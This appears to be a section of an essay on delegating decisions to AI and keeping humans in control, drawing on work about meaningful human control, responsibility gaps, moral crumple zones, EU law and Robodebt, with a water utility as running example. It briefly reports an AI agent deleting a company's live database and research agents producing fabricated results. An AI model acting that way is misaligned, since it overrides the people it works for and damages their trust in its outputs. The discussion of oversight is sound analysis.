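Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this view about both the pace and the incentives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a capability is much quicker than putting it to use, because organisations have to change how they work, and they change slowest where errors are dangerous. People can also control AI without understanding every decision it makes. Banks, factories and power grids already use audits, restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect applying such controls to AI to make up a growing share of human work.

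They also expect unreliable systems to make little business sense. The market for self-driving cars offers some support. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permit, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Waymo, which was more cautious, kept expanding. Caution was a competitive advantage in this case because the accident was public, Cruise was clearly responsible and the regulator could act within weeks.

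The coding studies show that software has changed faster than their account would suggest, although programmers can undo most errors in seconds. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. So far, progress has sped up. The Next Web reported that, by METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months by mid-2026, compared with every seven months earlier. Slow adoption may still delay the effects in hospitals and waterworks, but the systems available when they do adopt AI will be much more capable.

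*Reframing Superintelligence* (Eric Drexler, 2019) offers a different reply, arguing that people can get extremely capable AI without building a single agent that pursues long-term goals. They could use many separate services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources and then stopping. One service might design a pressure scheme, two others might look for flaws in it, and the managers would choose between competing designs. In Herrmann and colleagues' terms, this gives people the AI's accuracy while restricting its reach, much as the limit of one valve at a time does.

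The strongest reason to delegate more is that human decisions often turn out badly. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions in New York City could have reduced crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are uncertain because of selective labels: researchers can see whether defendants commit crimes on bail only if judges released them. But even if the true gain were half as large, leaving the decision to judges would still mean jailing many people who could be released without increasing crime.

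Slow decisions also do damage. Suppose the system identifies 520 pipes that need replacing, and an engineer has time to approve ten a week. If each pipe has a 0.5% chance of bursting in any week, more than 60 will burst before the engineer approves their replacement. At $100,000 per burst, the delay would cost the utility over $6 million. Correcting a few dozen wrong recommendations in that time would probably save less than that, because replacing a sound pipe wastes only $30,000.

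AI might also help people check more. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions about a story that the models could read but the judge could not. One model argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote passages, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Few real disputes come with a complete text and a program that can verify quotations, and many debates about a water network would depend on readings that one of the models had collected.

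### Where the two sides disagree

Neither side objects to delegating particular tasks, and both can accept that some skills will fade. One thing they disagree about is whether those who delegate will bear the losses soon enough to change their behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism fits accidents like Cruise's, while Christiano worries about harms that look like success in the accounts. Both could be right about different industries. If so, it would help a utility to know which of its possible failures would make the news.

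Drexler and Critch also differ on whether limits will last. Drexler's bounded services are safe as long as people keep them bounded, but a company can save time by letting one service call the next without waiting for a manager. Critch's automated companies start with assistant software that only recommends decisions. If Critch is right about competition, companies will remove the limits one at a time, each for a good commercial reason. It should be fairly easy to collect evidence on this by tracking the permissions organisations give the same system over several years.

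Checking may not keep up with the number of decisions. Suppose a utility's inspectors used to check 30 of the system's 100 decisions each day. With AI assistance they check 90, but the system now makes 1,000, so the share has fallen from 30% to 9%. The 90 checks still give a better estimate of an ordinary error rate than the 30 did, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. They are less reassuring about rare disasters, since a sample of 90 has a 40% chance of containing no example of a failure that occurs in 1% of decisions, and ten times as many decisions means ten times as many of those failures. The AI that helps the inspectors may also share the system's blind spots, given how correlated models' errors are.

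The most important disagreement about delegating the whole chain may be how long it would take to reverse. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology expects that a utility could return control of the valves from the system to engineers and accept some months of worse service. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the engineers will have left well before anyone wants to do this, and that the budget will depend on not replacing them. A utility that switched the system off for a week would find out which description fits it better, and would learn more than it would from another year of good results with the system on.

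## What human control and responsibility require

An engineer who can switch off an AI system that tests pipes may still have little influence over which pipes it tests or what it concludes from the results. If people no longer choose the steps of an inquiry, they need another way to direct it.

The most detailed account of what human control requires comes from a debate about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and diplomats wanted people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but had no agreed theory of what made control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions and suggests that they also apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. It argues that being "in the loop" isn't enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes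 on takes part in the process without controlling it.

### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change to match if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow. It gave good results because most of the wolf photographs showed snow, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

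The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person needn't be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

At the water utility, the two conditions require something different for each function:

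| Function | Tracking: what the system responds to | Tracing: who understands it and answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | It orders more tests where a burst would do more harm to residents | An engineer who knows which pipes it tends not to test |
| Analysing it | Its estimates follow the condition of the pipe, and not which crew took the reading | An analyst who knows which defensible options it chose |
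| Selecting a decision | Its recommendations change when the managers' priorities change | A manager who knows what its objective leaves out |
| Carrying the decision out | It postpones a shutoff if someone on the street needs water for dialysis | A supervisor who knows which valves it can move and how to stop it |

The utility can test for tracking by changing one input and watching how the system responds. For example, it could add a dialysis patient to a street's records and see whether the system becomes more likely to test the pipes there. The system that counted a burst as $40,000 would fail this test.

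Tracing can fail even in a well-staffed organisation, because it requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. The programmers may know a system's limits but assume that the managers are responsible for how they use it. The managers may accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. Together they have the necessary knowledge and concern, but no single person is in a position to prevent an accident.

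The account is a limited guide for the utility. It gives no figure for how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and it doesn't settle whether the reasons that count are the managers', the designers' or the legislators'. A system that carried out the managers' wish to neglect poor districts could therefore be under meaningful human control, though the residents would have a serious complaint against the managers.

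People can also gain control by simplifying the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't interact safely with cyclists. Limiting the utility's system to one valve at a time has a similar effect, because the system no longer has to recognise every situation where moving several at once would be dangerous.

### Harms that nobody could predict

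The tracing condition assumes that somebody can understand the system well enough to answer for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with learning machines this is sometimes impossible. The argument has three steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator answers for harm if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
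3. A machine that keeps learning after installation changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting times. But the lift learns by trial and error, so mistakes along the way are unavoidable.

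Matthias thought that human supervision often couldn't close the responsibility gap. If a hospital uses a machine to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist, it can't ask a pathologist to check each diagnosis. He didn't think giving up such machines was realistic either.

The argument depends on how much someone has to predict to be responsible. Matthias considered statistical predictions but rejected them, because a good average doesn't rule out a particular mistake. But people are often responsible for accepting a known risk. Suppose the utility knows that its system wrongly cuts off about one street in 500. It can't predict which street will be next, but it can decide whether that rate is acceptable and keep bottled water ready. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't shift the blame to the coin.

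This reply is weaker when nobody has measured the risk, or when the system fails in a way nobody had imagined. The utility might still be at fault for giving an untested system control of every valve. But if it had tested the system carefully, set sensible limits and suffered a freak accident anyway, Matthias could be right that nobody deserves blame. He points out that societies already spread the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

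### Making someone responsible in advance

Another reply is that whoever deploys a system is responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this argument by Mark Roorda, a scholar of military law. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that if commanders use them elsewhere, the blame traces back to that choice.

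Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require a person to be nearby when the weapon fires. But they object that a procedure can't give commanders the understanding it assumes they have. A commander would have to judge whether the weapon can follow the laws of war on a particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. The manager of a water utility faces an easier version of the same problem, and a job description that makes them "responsible for the AI system" doesn't give them the understanding they need.

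Assigning liability in advance works better for compensating people than for assigning blame. A legislature can make a company pay for damage without proof that anyone was careless, so a resident with a flooded basement gets compensation quickly. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge or intent, which a legislature can't create by naming someone as responsible. New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product, so its makers can be liable for defects without being at fault. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. However, Medsker and Virmani (2026) note in *The accountability vacuum* that the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

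Medsker and Virmani, who discuss AI agents in fields such as medicine and law, think responsibility disappears partly because of the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can adopt moral principles and answer for them. If an agent deletes a company's live database and the company blames the agent's "autonomous behaviour", that explanation leaves out the people who gave the agent permission to delete things.

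This answers part of Matthias's argument well. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agent would delete that database on that day, but somebody could have withheld the permission. People are then responsible for the limits they set rather than for each action the agent takes within them. This is also a reason to write the limits down, since otherwise nobody may remember choosing them.

### When the approver takes the blame

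Organisations may instead blame whoever was closest to the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun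 replacing on that model.

The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and Elish doesn't deny it. She doesn't oppose automation either, which has made flying much safer, but she objects to how people divide the blame. Regulators treated the autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, any failure after a proper handover was the pilot's.

A later case both supports and complicates her concern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video of the safety driver looking down spread quickly, and news coverage shifted towards the driver. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking had been disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The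 driver had been looking at a phone, so the blame was partly deserved. But Uber's safety plan relied on a person to monitor the car, and people are bad at monitoring reliable machines.

The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had spent months on the cases before the public heard about them, and partly because the technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong.

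An engineer with forty confirmations to complete in a morning is in a worse position than those technicians, because the signature suggests that the engineer did know. Before naming an approver, the utility should check that this person has the time, information and power to refuse, since otherwise it is just choosing who will take the blame.

### How the law decides who decided

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national law authorises. European regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

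Companies could try to get around the rule by having one company produce a score and another company's employee formally decide. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on such a case in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA refused to tell her in detail how it had calculated the score, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have left any explanation to the bank, which could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

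The ruling comes close to making real authority the legal test. The same score could count as a decision if one bank follows it almost automatically, and as advice if another bank investigates each case. The ruling would protect a household if the utility used a score to demand a deposit, but it would do little for a district whose pipes the system never tests, because Article 22 covers decisions about individuals.

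Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

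None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and the safety of water supplies, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

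The new regulation also clarified which systems count as safety components. A system used solely to improve efficiency doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system that controls valves would probably be covered, but one that only ranks pipes for replacement is harder to classify, because a poor ranking could leave a hospital without water, but only after people acted on it. Systems in use before the deadline are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

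In Europe, people get extra protection when a decision lacks real human involvement, but in the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich*, a man lost protection for that reason. A tax officer had entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to waive the interest on the man's tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so the man couldn't rely on it.

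Australia's social security law avoids that problem by treating a decision by an approved computer program as a decision by the head of the department. This makes the head formally responsible without requiring anyone to look at the case.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme applied a fixed rule, rather than AI, to compare the income people had reported each fortnight with tax office figures for their annual income, divided evenly over the year.

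Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The rule would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits without reporting it. If each dollar earned reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the rule would calculate a debt of A$6,500, although they owed nothing.

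Before Robodebt, officials had usually asked employers for payslips when the figures didn't match. Under the scheme, the department stopped gathering this evidence, which could have shown that it was wrong, and left the people it accused to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't respond or couldn't find the records, the department used the average and sent them a debt notice.

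The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Matthias's responsibility gap can't explain this, because the rule did not learn and anyone could have predicted its mistakes by hand. In its 2023 report, a royal commission criticised officials and ministers.

A source of data that the scheme didn't choose would have revealed the error. If even a fifth of the debts were wrong, checking employers' payslips in 20 randomly chosen cases would have had about a 99% chance of revealing at least one wrong debt. A second analysis of the same tax records, or a human approver looking at the same totals, would probably have missed the problem, because annual totals don't show when people earned the money.

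Catching the error might not have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no legal basis without new legislation. From 2017, members of a tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the department didn't appeal, so the question stayed out of the courts. The government conceded only when Deanna Amato sued in the Federal Court. The results of any check therefore need to reach someone who can halt the scheme and doesn't depend on its success.

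### Ways to keep people in charge

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written limits on delegated authority | Managers' time, and useful actions that the limits block | Situations that nobody foresaw |
| Data that the system doesn't choose | Tests that don't guide daily work | Harms that nobody measures |
| An independent second analysis | Paying for some of the work twice | Errors in data that both analyses use |
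| Decisions reserved for people | Delay | Options that the system left out |
| Records of who proposed what | Storage, privacy and time to read them | Anything that nobody looks for |

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that organisations write a delegation policy before building an agent. The policy sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In the paper's hospital example, an agent that helps to discharge patients may compare lists of medicines and draft instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign a discharge order. It must also stop if information has been missing from a patient's chart for two hours. The policy also covers which sources the agent may trust, what it may remember, and what it must log. A separate document must justify using an agent at all by setting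 a target in advance, such as cutting delays by 20% over 90 patients.

Arora and colleagues developed this with advice from two practitioners and haven't tested it in real use. The best evidence that agents follow written rules is still the experiment in which three models obeyed an explicit policy in at least 97.3% of cases. That rate is good enough for choosing which pipes to test, but an agent making 1,000 decisions could break the policy 27 times. If there are actions the agent must never take, the utility should withhold the access needed to take them.

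No policy can list everything an AI agent must not do. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who asked of flexible machines, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that they mustn't break the law or spend all the company's money on it. Listing what an agent may do and forbidding everything else handles this better than listing what it may not do, but it makes the agent less useful.

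**Data that the system doesn't choose.** The US tax authority audits some returns at random as well as those its software selects. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the software had no data on race. They used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. Selecting those with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, so catching tax evasion did not require the disparity. The authority later said it would change how it selected some audits. This is stronger evidence than exists for most of the other safeguards, because the random data showed that a working system could have chosen differently. The drawback is that some honest taxpayers have to go through an audit just to provide the data.

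**An independent second analysis.** In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of national income had average growth of −0.1%. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet and, with two colleagues, recalculated the figure as 2.2%. The original had left out five countries by mistake, but much of the difference came from choices about which years to include and how to weight countries. A second analyst can reveal such debatable choices as well as errors. The recalculation came three years later, however, after governments had cited the first figure. Before acting on its most expensive decisions, the utility could have a second analyst work on them without seeing the first analysis. Using another AI system would be cheaper but less independent.

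The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay warning that research agents could leave nobody clearly responsible for errors or fabricated results. The essay suggests strict limits on automating some decisions, such as who gets funding and which papers a journal accepts. It also suggests creating jobs for specialists who validate AI-assisted work. Unless these specialists can stop a paper or an experiment, they could easily end up taking the blame for errors they had no power to prevent.

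There is little direct evidence that reserving decisions for people works, and some reason to doubt that reserving only the final decision is enough. In the trial with the farming cooperative, people formally made the final recommendation, but the coin flips that determined earlier choices largely predicted what they recommended. A utility would do better to have people decide what question to ask, what cost to assign to a burst and which main methods to use. These decisions come up rarely, so people have time to think about them, and they influence thousands of later ones. Requiring a person to approve every pipe replacement would create a long queue and tire the approver.

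Investigators needed Flight 447's recorders, which lay on the seabed for two years, to work out what had happened. Organisations also need records of more ordinary decisions, since the analysts in the farming trial rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. A useful record would show who first suggested each option, what alternatives the system considered, and what the approver saw and for how long.

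Records don't prevent harm unless someone reads them in time, and a partial record can make blame less fair. In the Uber case, the public saw the driver look down long before it learned about the disabled brakes. If the utility logs every click its engineers make, it should also log who set the system's objective, who chose its permissions and who decided how many confirmations one engineer could handle in a morning.
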